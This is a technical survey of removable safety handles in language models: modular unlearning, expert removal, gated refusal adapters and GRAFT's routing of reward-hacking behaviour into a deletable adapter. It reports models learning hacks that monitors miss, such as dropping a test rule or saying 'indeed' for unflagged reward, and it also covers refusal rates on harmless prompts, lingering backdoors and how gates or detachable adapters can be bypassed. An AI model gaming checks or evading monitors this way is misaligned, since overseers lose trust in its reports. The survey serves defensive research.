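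The same basic method can also separate behaviours, as in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026). A related method called NULLs divides knowledge much more finely. Both still depend on the unwanted part being separable from the rest.

### Knowledge that is hard to separate

Some dual-use knowledge may overlap too much with general knowledge to be isolated in a module. Much of what someone would need to know to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology that medical students also need. If the developer puts all of it in the module, the model becomes bad at biology when the module is turned off, but putting only the most specialised papers there may leave the core with enough knowledge to be dangerous.

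Cloud and colleagues argue that gradient routing could at least make this choice less damaging, because it can isolate a narrower set of abilities than a filter that discards whole documents. The Wikipedia experiment gives this some support, because SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter and did less harm to medicine and chemistry. But the harm was still considerable, and they accept that removing one ability may unavoidably damage others that depend on it. Anthropic calls entanglement the deeper open problem, and it affects filtering as much as GRAM.

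Removing a module may become less effective as models get better at reasoning. In the discussion of the LessWrong post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could work out the missing knowledge. The reply was that a model would need a lot of extra computation and source material to do this, and that a company running its own model could watch for attempts. That answer is reasonable for a model that stays on a company's servers, but it doesn't help once the weights are public. A low score at predicting virology papers also wouldn't show whether the model could reconstruct the missing knowledge from the biology in its core.

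## Separating millions of sources, and dividing a model into experts

A module suits a subject as broad as virology, but many removal requests are much narrower. For example, a newspaper may demand that a developer remove one article from a model. The developer cannot know before training which of several million articles someone will object to, and cannot give each one its own group of neurons, as GRAM does for subjects. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) solve this with models they call NULLs, in which articles share neurons in different combinations.

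### A mask for every article

Each MLP block in NULLs has two sets of neurons. The backbone is on for all text. The other neurons form a pool of "sinks", and each source of text, such as an article, turns on its own small selection from the pool. For text from source $s$, the block computes

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{j\in\text{backbone}} v_j a_j+\sum_{j\in\text{pool}} m_j(s)\,v_j a_j ,$$

where $a_j$ is the activity of neuron $j$ and $v_j$ its outgoing weights. The mask $m(s)$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which sinks are on. A pseudo-random number generator produces it from the article's title, so the same title always gives the same mask and nobody has to store six million of them. Otherwise training is ordinary. The gradient reaches every neuron that is on, and nobody labels which facts belong to which article.

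Even so, facts found in only one article end up mostly in that article's sinks. Suppose a single article names the architect of a small-town library. When the model trains on that article, the backbone and the article's sinks both begin to learn the name. Before the model returns to the article, it trains on millions of others. All of them change the backbone and partly overwrite the name, but only a small fraction change any particular sink. The name therefore lasts longer in the sinks, which soon predict it well. The backbone then has little left to learn, and it gradually loses what it had learned of the name. This resembles the absorption that may explain GRAM's results with missing labels.

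A fact that many articles repeat, such as the capital of France, instead stays in the backbone, because the backbone is on for every one of those articles and keeps relearning the fact.

### Two ways to switch an article off

Ghosal and colleagues' Wikipedia model has 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks in each block, with 100 sinks on for each article. The sets for two articles share $100\times100/8000=1.25$ sinks on average, so they are almost entirely different. But each sink is on for one article in 80, or about 75,000 of the roughly 6 million articles, so only the combination of sinks is unique to an article.

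One way for an operator to remove an article is to skip its mask, so that the model never runs with that combination again. This changes no weights and leaves the other articles intact. However, the article's contribution is still in the weights, and anyone with the weights, the title and the generator can apply the mask again. Skipping therefore suits a developer that keeps the model on its own servers.

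The other way is to set the weights of those 100 neurons to zero permanently. This would still work after the developer published the weights, but it would also take an average of 1.25 sinks from every other article. One removal would probably do little harm, but each removal deletes an eightieth of the remaining pool. After about 55 removals, half of the pool would be gone, along with half of the sinks of every article meant to stay. Ghosal and colleagues describe both ways, but their experiments test only skipping.

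### How well skipping works

Because the model always needs a mask, the "off" condition in the tests applies the mask of the other article with the most similar text. For an article about a battle, that might be the article about the war. This is a sensible imitation of a model that never saw the article, but it leaves some sinks on. If the model still produces a fact from the article, that fact could be stored in the neighbouring article's sinks rather than in the backbone, so the tests don't show how much the backbone stores by itself.

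The main test used a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on seven passes through Wikipedia. Ghosal and colleagues turned sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions, each with a correct answer and several plausible wrong ones. They scored the model by its truth ratio, which is the probability of the correct answer divided by the average probability of the wrong ones, after adjusting for length. They counted a fact as known if the ratio was above 1.

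They compared the model with one retrained without the target articles, and sorted the facts into three kinds. Shared facts also appeared in other articles. Unique and inferred facts appeared only in the target article, but the retrained model got the unique facts wrong and the inferred ones right, presumably by working them out from related knowledge. With the target's mask off, the model lost the unique facts and kept the other two kinds, closely matching the retrained model. Two post-hoc unlearning methods did much worse, damaging related facts from other articles about as quickly as facts from the target.

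A second test removed something larger, the seven Harry Potter books. The researchers sorted ordinary web text into 5,000 clusters by meaning and treated the books as one more source. With the books' mask off, the model's loss on their text matched that of a model that had never seen them, and it stayed close to that model's loss when the researchers tried to train the knowledge back in. Given the opening words about Mr. and Mrs. Dursley of Privet Drive, the model went on to mention Hogwarts with the mask on, but wrote about a city council meeting with it off.

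The number of sinks per article mainly determines how much the model memorizes. In models trained on a quarter of Wikipedia, raising the number from 50 to 250 increased the average truth ratio from about 1 to 5.8 with the mask on, but had no consistent effect with the mask off. Shrinking the pool of sinks so that masks overlapped more let a little knowledge leak into the backbone, which fits the explanation that sinks hold facts because other articles disturb them less.

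NULLs averaged 56.0% on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for a standard transformer with the same number of parameters. This is encouraging, but these benchmarks could easily miss a modest loss. On Winogrande, for example, where every question has two options, both models scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

The method's main strength is that it keeps whatever several sources have in common. This is right for a copyright claim, but it would make the method a poor way to control dual-use knowledge. A dangerous fact about a virus may appear in dozens of papers, and removing one of them would leave the fact in the model. A developer could define all virology papers as a single source, as with the Harry Potter books, and get something close to a GRAM module, but would have to do so before training. There is also no separate mask for a person who appears in 300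 articles and wants to be forgotten. Ghosal and colleagues leave such requests as an open problem.

### Why an ordinary expert is not a switch

Many large language models already have separate parts, for reasons that have nothing to do with control. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block consists of many small MLPs, the experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get one score per expert, turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$, and runs only the $k$ most probable experts:

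$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i\in\text{top }k} p_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

The purpose is efficiency. A model can have 14 billion parameters and use only 1 billion of them on any one token.

An operator can easily delete an expert by removing its row from the router's matrix, and the router then picks from the remaining experts. If a model had a virology expert, the operator could control the model's use of virology this way with no extra work. But ordinary training doesn't particularly push the router to sort text by topic. The router chooses experts anew for every token in every layer. Developers also usually add a load-balancing loss, which spreads tokens evenly over the experts. When they compute this loss over only a few documents at a time, it pushes tokens from the same document to different experts.

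In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped tokens by the experts that an ordinary mixture-of-experts model used for them. The groups were categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, which appear in text on any subject.

Neurons inside experts do specialise by topic, but the specialised ones are spread over experts that also do other work. In each of six models, *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the 6.25% of neurons within experts that contributed most to each kind of text, such as medicine, mathematics or code. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared only 15–24%. For each kind of text, a minority of experts held more than their share of the neurons important to that kind alone, and together these experts held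 66–83% of such neurons. Deleting those experts would leave the remaining neurons in place and also harm the model's performance on other subjects.

Experts can also cover for one another. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed the seven most heavily weighted active experts in one layer at a time of OLMoE, a small open model. The median loss rose by less than 0.02 in every layer tested, but the average rose by 0.43 in one late layer because the loss increased sharply on a minority of tokens. Single facts are also hard to remove. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) identified experts in GLM-4.5-Air linked to particular questions and switched them off. The model lost the answer in every language for only 69 of 381 questions, or 18%.

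Research on experts often conflates two claims that need different tests. The first is that a subset of experts is enough for a task, which an evaluator tests by deleting all the others. The second is that removing a subset removes a capability, which an evaluator tests by deleting only that subset. If a library has a copy of every biology book on each of two floors, a biologist needs only one floor, but closing either one leaves every biology book available. A developer who wants to save memory needs the first claim to be true, while a handle depends on the second.

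### Assigning experts by label

An early design dispensed with the learned router. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, gave each of eight kinds of text, such as court opinions and medical papers, its own expert in every layer, and used the document's label to choose the expert during training. They then tested removal directly. The table gives perplexities for their smallest model, where higher means worse at predicting the text:

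| Text | Its expert on | Its expert removed | Retrained without this text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| News | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Removing an expert came fairly close to never training on its text. The remaining gap may come from the attention weights and token embeddings, which were trained on all eight kinds of text. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing an expert does not guarantee that the model has forgotten that expert's text, because these parts are shared.

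*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) closes that gap by freezing the shared parts. It is designed for organisations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data. Each data owner starts from the same public model with 7 billion parameters and copies its MLP blocks to make a new expert. The owner trains this expert and its row of the router on private text, while the public expert and the attention weights stay frozen. The owner sends back only the new weights, and the developer combines everyone's experts by stacking the router rows. The full version has eight experts and 37 billion parameters.

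Withdrawing an expert removes everything the model learned from the owner's data, since that data was never used to train any other expert or the attention weights. This guarantee is stronger than NULLs or GRAM can offer, but isolation can reduce performance. A four-expert version averaged 47.8 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 51.5 for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the same data with twice the compute. With equal compute, and therefore half the data, the ordinary model scored 46.3. Some of the owner's text can also be extracted while the expert is in use. From 10,000 sampled mathematics documents, the researchers could extract 0.7% almost word for word, compared with 0.1% from a model that wasn't trained on them.

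However, withdrawing data does not necessarily remove a capability. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on other tasks. But the public model, trained without news articles, already scored 76.0 at writing news, compared with 80.7 for the full model, so there was little ability to remove. Removing the mathematics expert would be a harder test, because the public model scored only 8.2 on mathematics and the full model scored 48.5.

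### Letting topics form their own groups

Both of these designs need someone to sort the data into a few categories in advance. Wang and colleagues' model, EMO, uses only the boundaries between documents. Each of its blocks has 128 experts, 8 of which run for any token. During training, the router averages its probabilities over a whole document, keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages, and selects every token's experts from that pool. Since a document usually stays on one topic, experts that run together tend to specialise in the same topics. The researchers draw $d$ at random for each document, because models trained with a single pool size did worse when they later ran with a different number of experts. They also compute the load-balancing loss over many documents at once, so that it spreads different documents over the experts instead of scattering each document's tokens.

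The groups of tokens that emerged were indeed topics, such as health, US politics, and film and music reviews. To test whether a few experts were enough for a subject, Wang and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 school and university subjects, and two other benchmarks. For each subject area, they kept the experts that the router favoured on some sample questions and deleted the rest. Keeping 25% of the experts lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and keeping 12.5% lowered it by about 3. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model lost about 10 and 15 points with the same cuts. These losses are large because the complete model scores only 42% on MMLU, and guessing gives 25%.

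The whole EMO model performed about as well as the ordinary one, though slightly worse on school mathematics problems (12.0% against 13.9%). Applying the document rule only in the last 50 billion tokens of training produced the same effect, but weaker. With a quarter of the experts, that model scored 38.8% on MMLU, compared with 41.4% for EMO. This suggests developers may be able to give an existing model some of this structure without retraining it from scratch.

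All of this is evidence for the first claim, that a subset is enough. Wang and colleagues suggest that an operator could disable the experts for gambling or biomedical knowledge, but leave this as future work. It may not work well, because if an operator deleted the 32 experts most used for biology, the router would pass biology tokens to the next best of the remaining 96. Since $d$ was often large during training, many of those experts must have trained on biology documents too. On the other hand, small subsets did badly on MMLU's miscellaneous category, which suggests that they lack knowledge of other subjects. Deleting the biology experts and retesting the model on biology would be an easy experiment, since its weights are public.

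### Moving knowledge into new experts

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, did test removal on three recent mixture-of-experts models. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to every layer of a finished model. The new experts begin as copies of existing experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text. Further training then follows rules similar to Shilov and colleagues' selective gradient masking, with the new experts in place of the reserved weights. Two extra losses train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them.

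To measure the result, the researchers used multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. The scores for Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters, were:

| Version of the model | Hazardous biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts removed | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| New experts removed, then cleanup | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| The same, with the new experts put back | 80.8% | 80.1% |
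| Cleanup of the original model only | 41.6% | 81.8% |

Removing the new experts lowered the score by about 20 points, but the model still scored far above chance. The choice of experts matters: in a control on another model, Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of old experts at random lowered it only to 78.9%. But much of the knowledge was evidently still in the old experts, or in the attention weights, which this training never changes. Gradient masking can stop a model from storing new knowledge in the wrong place, but it doesn't erase knowledge already stored there.

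The rest of the drop came from the cleanup, an unlearning method applied after training that scrambles the model's hidden states on hazardous text. Most of the accompanying loss on MMLU was in biology and health, so the side effects were again worst in subjects close to the target.

Jin and colleagues conclude from the fourth row that the new experts hold the hazardous knowledge, since restoring them recovers almost the whole score. But the restored experts may instead carry biology text past the scrambled weights, so that the rest of the network can use knowledge it had all along. The 62.9% score before the cleanup makes this plausible. The difference hardly matters for a company that serves both versions from its own computers. But if the company publishes the smaller version, the published weights might contain some of the knowledge, hidden only by the cleanup.

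## Adapters that switch a behaviour on or off

An operator who wants to control how a model behaves, rather than what it knows, doesn't need new experts or another round of pretraining. A gated adapter is enough, such as one that makes a finished model refuse certain requests. For an input $h$ to a weight matrix $W$, the output with the adapter attached is

$$Wh+g\,BAh,$$

where $g$ is the gate and $B$ now includes the constant $\alpha/r$ from the earlier formula.

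If $W$ is again 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, $A$ turns the 4,096 numbers in $h$ into 16, and $B$ turns those 16 back into 4,096. Together they have 131,072 weights, or 0.78% as many as $W$. The low rank limits what the adapter can do, because the correction is always a mixture of the 16 columns of $B$, whatever $h$ is.

If $W$ contributes 2 to one number in the output and the adapter contributes −3, the result is 2 with $g=0$, 0.5 with $g=0.5$, and −1 with $g=1$. If the next step in the network replaces negative values with 0, it passes on 2, 0.5 and 0. Raising $g$ from 0 to 0.5 therefore lowers the value passed on by 1.5, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowers it by only 0.5. Setting a gate to one half halves every correction the adapter makes, but it doesn't necessarily halve the behaviour, so an operator has to measure what each setting does.

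### Setting the gate by hand or by classifier

Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of gate with the same adapters in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*. The adapters run beside the model and leave its hidden states unchanged. The gate mixes the model's logits with safe logits from the adapter, as $(1-g)\,z_{\text{model}}+g\,z_{\text{safe}}$. The researchers used Zephyr-7B, a model without safety training of its own.

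An adapter made from copies of the model's last two layers cut a score for harmful answers by 86% and kept 92% of the model's conversation score when its gate was fully on for every prompt. The researchers then used a classifier to turn the same adapter on only for prompts labelled unsafe. The harm score fell by 81%, and the conversation score didn't fall.

Intermediate settings were less useful. With a smaller adapter, the best fixed setting removed only 45% of the harm and lowered the conversation score by 9%. A fixed setting applies the same compromise to every prompt, whereas a classifier allows different settings for harmful and harmless ones.

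### A gate computed from the prompt

*CLEAR* builds the classifier into the model. The prompt first passes through the frozen model with the adapter off. A small network, the gate, takes the average of the hidden states from three of the middle and later layers and outputs a number $g$ between 0 and 1. The model then writes its whole answer with the adapter scaled by $g$. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the gate and the adapter together have 5.5 million weights, or 0.07% of the total.

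The training data consists of about 260,000 prompts, half safe and half unsafe. Some of the unsafe ones are disguised, and some of the safe ones look dangerous. The gate learns from all of them, with extra weight on these confusing cases. A further loss compares each unsafe prompt $u$ with each safe prompt $s$ in the same batch:

$$\max\{0,\;m-(g_u-g_s)\}.$$

With a margin $m$ of 0.7, an unsafe prompt scored 0.8 and a safe prompt scored 0.3 give a penalty of 0.2, because the gap between their scores is 0.5, which is 0.2 short of the margin. The adapter itself is trained only on unsafe prompts, each paired with a refusal or a safe alternative answer.

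The table compares CLEAR on Llama 3 with an adapter that is always on and with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model:

| Measure | Original | Fine-tuned | Adapter always on | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeed | 32.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Harmless but alarming prompts refused | 2.8% | 10.8% | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| School mathematics | 75.1% | 66.3% | 66.7% | 73.5% |
| MMLU | 66.8% | 63.9% | 64.2% | 63.6% |

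The mathematics result is the main argument for a computed gate, since CLEAR avoided most of the loss that the other two methods caused. The MMLU result is less encouraging, because a fully closed gate can't change any answers, so the three-point drop means the gate was at least partly open on some exam questions. The same thing happened with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose mathematics score fell from 46.5% to 41.6%. It also refused 9.6% of the harmless prompts that sound alarming, compared with 4.4% when the adapter was always on.

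Results for Qwen models suggest that the gate sometimes does little. In the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, gate scores were on average only 0.09 higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones. The success rate of harmful requests still fell from 22.5% to 0.25%, and mathematics performance did not suffer. The adapter was evidently about as active on safe prompts as on unsafe ones, but did little damage. The Qwen tests did not include an always-on adapter for comparison, so they don't show how much the gate contributed. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average difference was 0.24, and the gate scored a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one 96% of the time.

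### When the gate is wrong

If the gate mistakes a harmless prompt for a harmful one, the user gets an unnecessary refusal. If it misses a harmful prompt, the user gets a response close to the original model's, so the damage depends on how safe that model was. For the Llama model, 32% of harmful requests succeeded without the adapter. If the gate missed one harmful prompt in 20 at random, about 1.6% of harmful requests would succeed. The figure would be higher for Zephyr-7B, which, without its adapter, gave unsafe answers to 85% of the prompts in one set of jailbreak tests.

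Attackers, though, can rephrase a request until the gate's score is low, so they can target the gate as well as the refusals. CLEAR also computes $g$ only once, before the answer begins, so the gate would not change if a conversation or a long task turned harmful later within the same answer. The published tests cover only single requests.

An operator who sets the gate by hand knows which version of the model each user has. If the gate is computed instead, the operator cannot be sure that the safeguard is on, because that depends on the wording of each prompt. The operator could impose a minimum value on $g$, but harmless prompts would then again be subject to some of the drawbacks that the gate was meant to avoid.

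### Adapters for authorised users

Gating is easier when it depends on who the user is, because the operator already knows which customer has logged in. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) describes a system for a company that sells chatbot features separately, such as mathematics or writing database queries. When a customer logs in, the company attaches a refusal adapter for each feature the customer hasn't bought. Attaching an adapter takes about a second.

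To make the refusals hard to bypass, He and colleagues searched during training for the small change to the hidden states that would most weaken each refusal, and trained the adapter to refuse anyway. The strongest attack they tried succeeded at most 5% of the time. The same attack succeeded 68–97% of the time, without the password, against models fine-tuned to unlock a feature when given a password.

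When several refusal adapters were used together, their corrections added up and the model answered every prompt with "Sorry, sorry". The researchers therefore capped the spectral norm of the combined correction in each layer at a fraction $\tau$ of the strongest single adapter's norm. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input. For example, two adapters of norm 1 that push in the same direction have a sum of norm 2, so with $\tau=0.8$ the company would multiply that sum by 0.4. After this change, locked features stayed locked and the others mostly worked as before. The main exception was that locking general knowledge lowered Llama's mathematics score from 28% to 22%, because the general-knowledge questions included some mathematics.

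*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* instead puts the valuable material in the adapter. An organisation trains one adapter on its private documents and another on copies with personal details removed. A request with a valid key gets the first adapter, and any other request gets the second. The gate reads only the hidden state of the key, which is the first token after the start marker. In these models a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so nothing a user writes after the key can change which adapter is used. CLEAR's gate lacks this protection because it has to read the whole prompt.

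In the tests, the gate always chose the right adapter. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, an attacker who tried to fill a gap in a court case from a list of 50 names picked the correct one 53% of the time with the key and 7.5% without it. But even a perfect gate did not fully protect the training data, because the second adapter, which everyone without the key gets, also leaked information. When an attacker tried to tell whether a given record had been in the training data, the AUC was 0.69 with the key and 0.63 without it, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC without the key fell to 0.50 only when the researchers trained the second adapter with differential privacy, which limits and blurs the effect of any single record.

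### Who can detach what

If the weights become public, it matters a great deal whether the adapter supplies a capability or blocks it. Leaving off a refusal adapter unlocks the mathematics feature it blocks, and returns CLEAR's Llama model to its original 32% success rate for harmful requests. *CLEAR* also reports tests against an attacker who can alter hidden states as the model runs, but someone with that much access could just set $g$ to zero.

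A developer could add $BA$ permanently to $W$ and publish only the sum, leaving no separate adapter to remove. This merging can't work for CLEAR, because its $g$ changes with every prompt. If the adapter is fixed, anyone with a copy of the original model could subtract its weights from the published ones to recover $BA$, and anyone else could try to remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

If the adapter holds the capability instead, the developer can publish the base model and keep the adapter private. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) argues that withholding weights undermines the purpose of an open release, and that distributing adapters securely becomes impractical with many tiers of access or very large models. These are real drawbacks, but the arrangement's security depends on withholding the adapter, because anyone with a leaked copy could attach it directly without a key.

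### Learning a bad habit in a disposable adapter

If no user should have access to a behaviour, the developer can put it in an adapter and delete the adapter. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train an adapter only on examples of the unwanted behaviour. They then freeze it and keep it attached while they train a second adapter on data that mixes wanted and unwanted behaviour. The frozen adapter already produces the unwanted behaviour, so training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. In one test, the training answers were in French encoded with a letter-shifting cipher. After the researchers deleted the first adapter, the model could write French but had not reliably learned the cipher.

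This requires examples of the unwanted behaviour in advance, which developers often don't have for reward hacking. Reinforcement learning rewards any output that passes a check, so a model can learn to pass the check without doing the intended task. Developers can use a monitor to flag such cheating, and either subtract reward from the flagged attempts (a penalty) or leave them out of training (filtering). But if the monitor misses some kinds of cheating, those remain the best way to earn an easy reward under either method.

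GRAFT, the method in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, uses the monitor to choose which weights learn and leaves the reward alone. It adds two adapters to a frozen model, a "retain" adapter to keep and a "forget" adapter to delete:

| Attempt | Adapters on | Adapters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Both | Both |
| Flagged as a hack | Both | Forget only, with the gradient doubled |
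| Practice on separate tasks | Retain only | Retain only |

The separate tasks, on which the model cannot cheat, train it in the form it will have after deletion. The doubling makes up for the update that the retain adapter misses. Without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged hacks less than undetected ones, and the monitor would again act as a penalty.

The scoring also needs a correction. The model attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose two flagged hacks and one honest solution each earn 1, and an honest failure earns 0. The average is 0.75, so the honest solution scores +0.25 and the failure −0.75. The retain adapter learns only from these two attempts, so the penalty would outweigh the reward. GRAFT leaves the flagged attempts out of the average, which becomes 0.5, and the two honest attempts then score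 +0.5 and −0.5.

The adapters are extra MLP neurons, because LoRA adapters separated the behaviour less well. Two LoRA adapters on the same matrix give the output $(W+\Delta_1+\Delta_2)h$, so they affect it only through their sum. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ could take any values, the loss would have the same gradient for both, and every unflagged attempt would change them identically. LoRA's low rank weakens this effect but probably doesn't remove it. Roland and colleagues found that the type of adapter hardly mattered for GRAM's modules, perhaps because GRAM doesn't train two modules on the same labelled text.

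### Results compared with penalties and filtering

The main test used Qwen3-8B and an arithmetic game. Given 44, 19 and 35, for example, the model must write an expression that equals 98 and uses each number once. It returns its solution and the program that tests the solution. It can therefore cheat by making the test accept anything, by removing the rule about using each number once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught every case where the model made the test accept anything, but no cases of the other two hacks. Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 4.7% of problems.

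With a penalty, the model stopped using the hack that the monitor could see, but instead removed the rule about the numbers on about 26% of problems. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that it was honest. With GRAFT, the model used the visible hack on up to 38% of problems during training, but after the researchers deleted the forget adapter, it cheated on 1.6%. On a version of the game where cheating was impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training, roughly matching the best of the other methods. Training both adapters on everything and then deleting one left a hacking rate of about 22%, so most of the improvement came from the routing.

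GRAFT also did better than inoculation prompting, which instructs the model to misbehave during training and drops the instruction afterwards. That advantage disappeared when only half of the problems allowed cheating.

The researchers then trained a model with 135 million parameters on six very simple tasks. In one, the model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earns extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor doesn't flag "indeed", so a model penalised for flagged hacks learned to say that a banana is *indeed* yellow. Across the six tasks, penalties and filtering left high rates of undetected hacking, and GRAFT reduced hacking more than either. However, GRAFT's practice tasks were the same tasks with a penalty for flagged hacks, so the method tested was partly a hybrid of GRAFT and penalties.

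In a larger test, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained reward hacking, and only a fifth of those were labelled. The researchers then explicitly told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks. The GRAFT model never cheated, while the untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated about 30% of the time. Without the instruction to cheat, the rates were below 5% for most methods, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run. The paper concedes that users don't always want a model that ignores a request to look for weaknesses in a test.

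### Why it works, and when it doesn't

The likely explanations differ between the tests. In the arithmetic game, the model already earned full reward with the hack that the monitor could see, so discovering others would have added little. This can't explain the coding results, because those training sessions were fixed in advance. Two other explanations are possible there, though the evidence for both is weak. The forget adapter may have made undetected hacks easier to predict as well, leaving the retain adapter less to learn from them, much as in Riché and colleagues' method. Undetected hacks may also have strengthened features already in the forget adapter, which is the absorption proposed for GRAM.

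All of these explanations depend on the forget adapter generalising from visible hacks to invisible ones, which it sometimes fails to do. In a toy addition task, swapping which words the monitor could detect left the GRAFT model hacking about 60% of the time.

Models trained with GRAFT also often learned the intended task less well than models trained with penalties. Unflagged attempts train both adapters, so deleting the forget adapter can remove some of the useful skill too. In one version of a sorting task, the model cheated so consistently that it produced almost no honest solutions to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better there because it made honest attempts worth more. The monitors were simple rules rather than language models. The researchers also chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail, so the results show that GRAFT can help in such cases, but not how common they are.

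### What remains after deletion

Deleting an adapter has an advantage over adding a detachable safeguard, because nobody can reattach the adapter once the developer has deleted it. However, deletion removes only what that adapter learned. The frozen Qwen3-32B cheated on about 30% of tasks when told to, and the finished GRAFT model is that same model plus the retain adapter. The drop to zero must therefore come from the retain adapter, which acts as a detachable safeguard because someone with the weights could remove it and get the 30% back.

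Some of the unwanted behaviour can also end up in the part that the developer keeps. Riché and colleagues found prompts that still triggered it after they had discarded the inoculation adapter. These backdoors were fewer and much weaker than those left by inoculation prompting. Adding gates that adjusted the adapters during training helped the model keep more of the wanted behaviour, but also made the backdoors more common.

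## Measuring what a handle costs in capability

Most handles, like GRAFT's adapters, reduce the model's capability somewhat. To measure the loss, a developer needs a twin, which is a second model with the same training data and compute but no handle. Detaching an adapter gives back the original model, which serves as the twin. If the handle was built in during pretraining, the developer has to pretrain the twin separately. For example, switching off every module in a GRAM model doesn't produce a twin, because the remaining model was trained alongside modules the whole time.

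### What a fair comparison needs

A handle usually adds weights, so twins can't be equal in every respect. Guide Labs' concept layer shows how much the choice matters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* counts the arithmetic operations needed to train on one token as

$$M=\underbrace{6P+12LdN}_{\text{transformer}}+\underbrace{12dn+6(2dR+Rm)}_{\text{concept layer}} .$$

Here the transformer has $P$ weights, $L$ layers and hidden states of $d$ numbers, and reads texts of $N$ tokens. The layer has $n$ named and $m$ unknown concepts, and $R=256$ is the rank of the compressed table of unknown concepts. Because $n$ and $m$ are the same for every model, the layer is a much heavier burden on small ones. Putting the published dimensions into the formula gives the last column:

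| Transformer's parameters | Layer's share of all parameters | Extra compute per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 89% | 191% |
| 200 million | 38% | 31% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% | 10% |
| 8 billion | 4% | 3% |

It is usually better to compare the twins at equal compute than on equal amounts of training text, because the developer pays for compute. Comparing them on equal text leaves out the extra compute the handle needs, which makes the handle look better than it is. At equal compute, the smallest model with the layer is trained on only about a third as much text as its twin.

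Training compute doesn't account for all the work, though. Guide Labs had to label its whole pretraining corpus. It also ran five small experiments to choose settings for the concept layer, because nobody had established defaults. An adapter for refusals needs far less of this work, but someone still has to collect and label the prompts.

The tests should cover general ability, the subjects closest to the handle's target, and whatever the handle is supposed to leave on. They should also cover each setting that customers will get. GRAM, for instance, did worse on general text with all four modules on than with only one on. Ideally, the developer trains each twin more than once, since two runs of the same recipe can differ by chance.

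### Accuracy and the length of the concept list

A strict bottleneck, with no side channel, loses accuracy mainly because its list of attributes omits information the task needs. Suppose a classifier has to tell apart 200 equally common bird species that have only 100 different combinations of the listed attributes. Even if the model predicts every attribute perfectly, it can't get more than half of the birds right, because it has to guess between species with the same combination.

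Espinosa Zarlenga measured this by training bottlenecks on shorter and shorter lists of bird attributes. Accuracy fell as the lists shrank, most of all with independent training, which limits leakage. The list of 22 attributes came from randomly keeping 7 of the 28 attribute groups, such as wing colour or size. As described earlier, adding a side channel with that list raised accuracy by about 26 percentage points. Espinosa Zarlenga also built a sensible comparison for models with a side channel: a model with the same 500 unlabelled neurons, trained with no weight on the concept labels, so that the two had about the same capacity.

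Models that use the full list of 112 attributes lose much less accuracy, especially with joint training, which can recover some accuracy through leakage. However, correcting a concept overwrites the leaked information along with the concept score. On a set of animal photographs with only 9 of 85 attributes labelled, some leaky models started out more accurate than the independent model but lost accuracy when Espinosa Zarlenga corrected their concepts. A side channel avoids this problem because corrections leave it unchanged.

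Having a language model write a longer list of concepts helps with the labelling but doesn't remove the loss in capability. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that bottlenecks with automatically generated concepts still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks in their own developers' evaluations.

### Language models with and without a concept layer

A language model's concept layer has a side channel from the start, so it should reduce capability less. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) compared pairs of models, with and without the layer, at three sizes. Some pairs generated text from left to right, and others were diffusion models like Steerling-8B. The two models in each pair had the same transformer and training data, and their average accuracy on five benchmarks was nearly the same throughout training. The paper, whose authors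 founded or work at Guide Labs, calls interpretability a "fixed tax". However, the paired models differed in total parameters and compute, so the comparison did not account for the layer's overhead.

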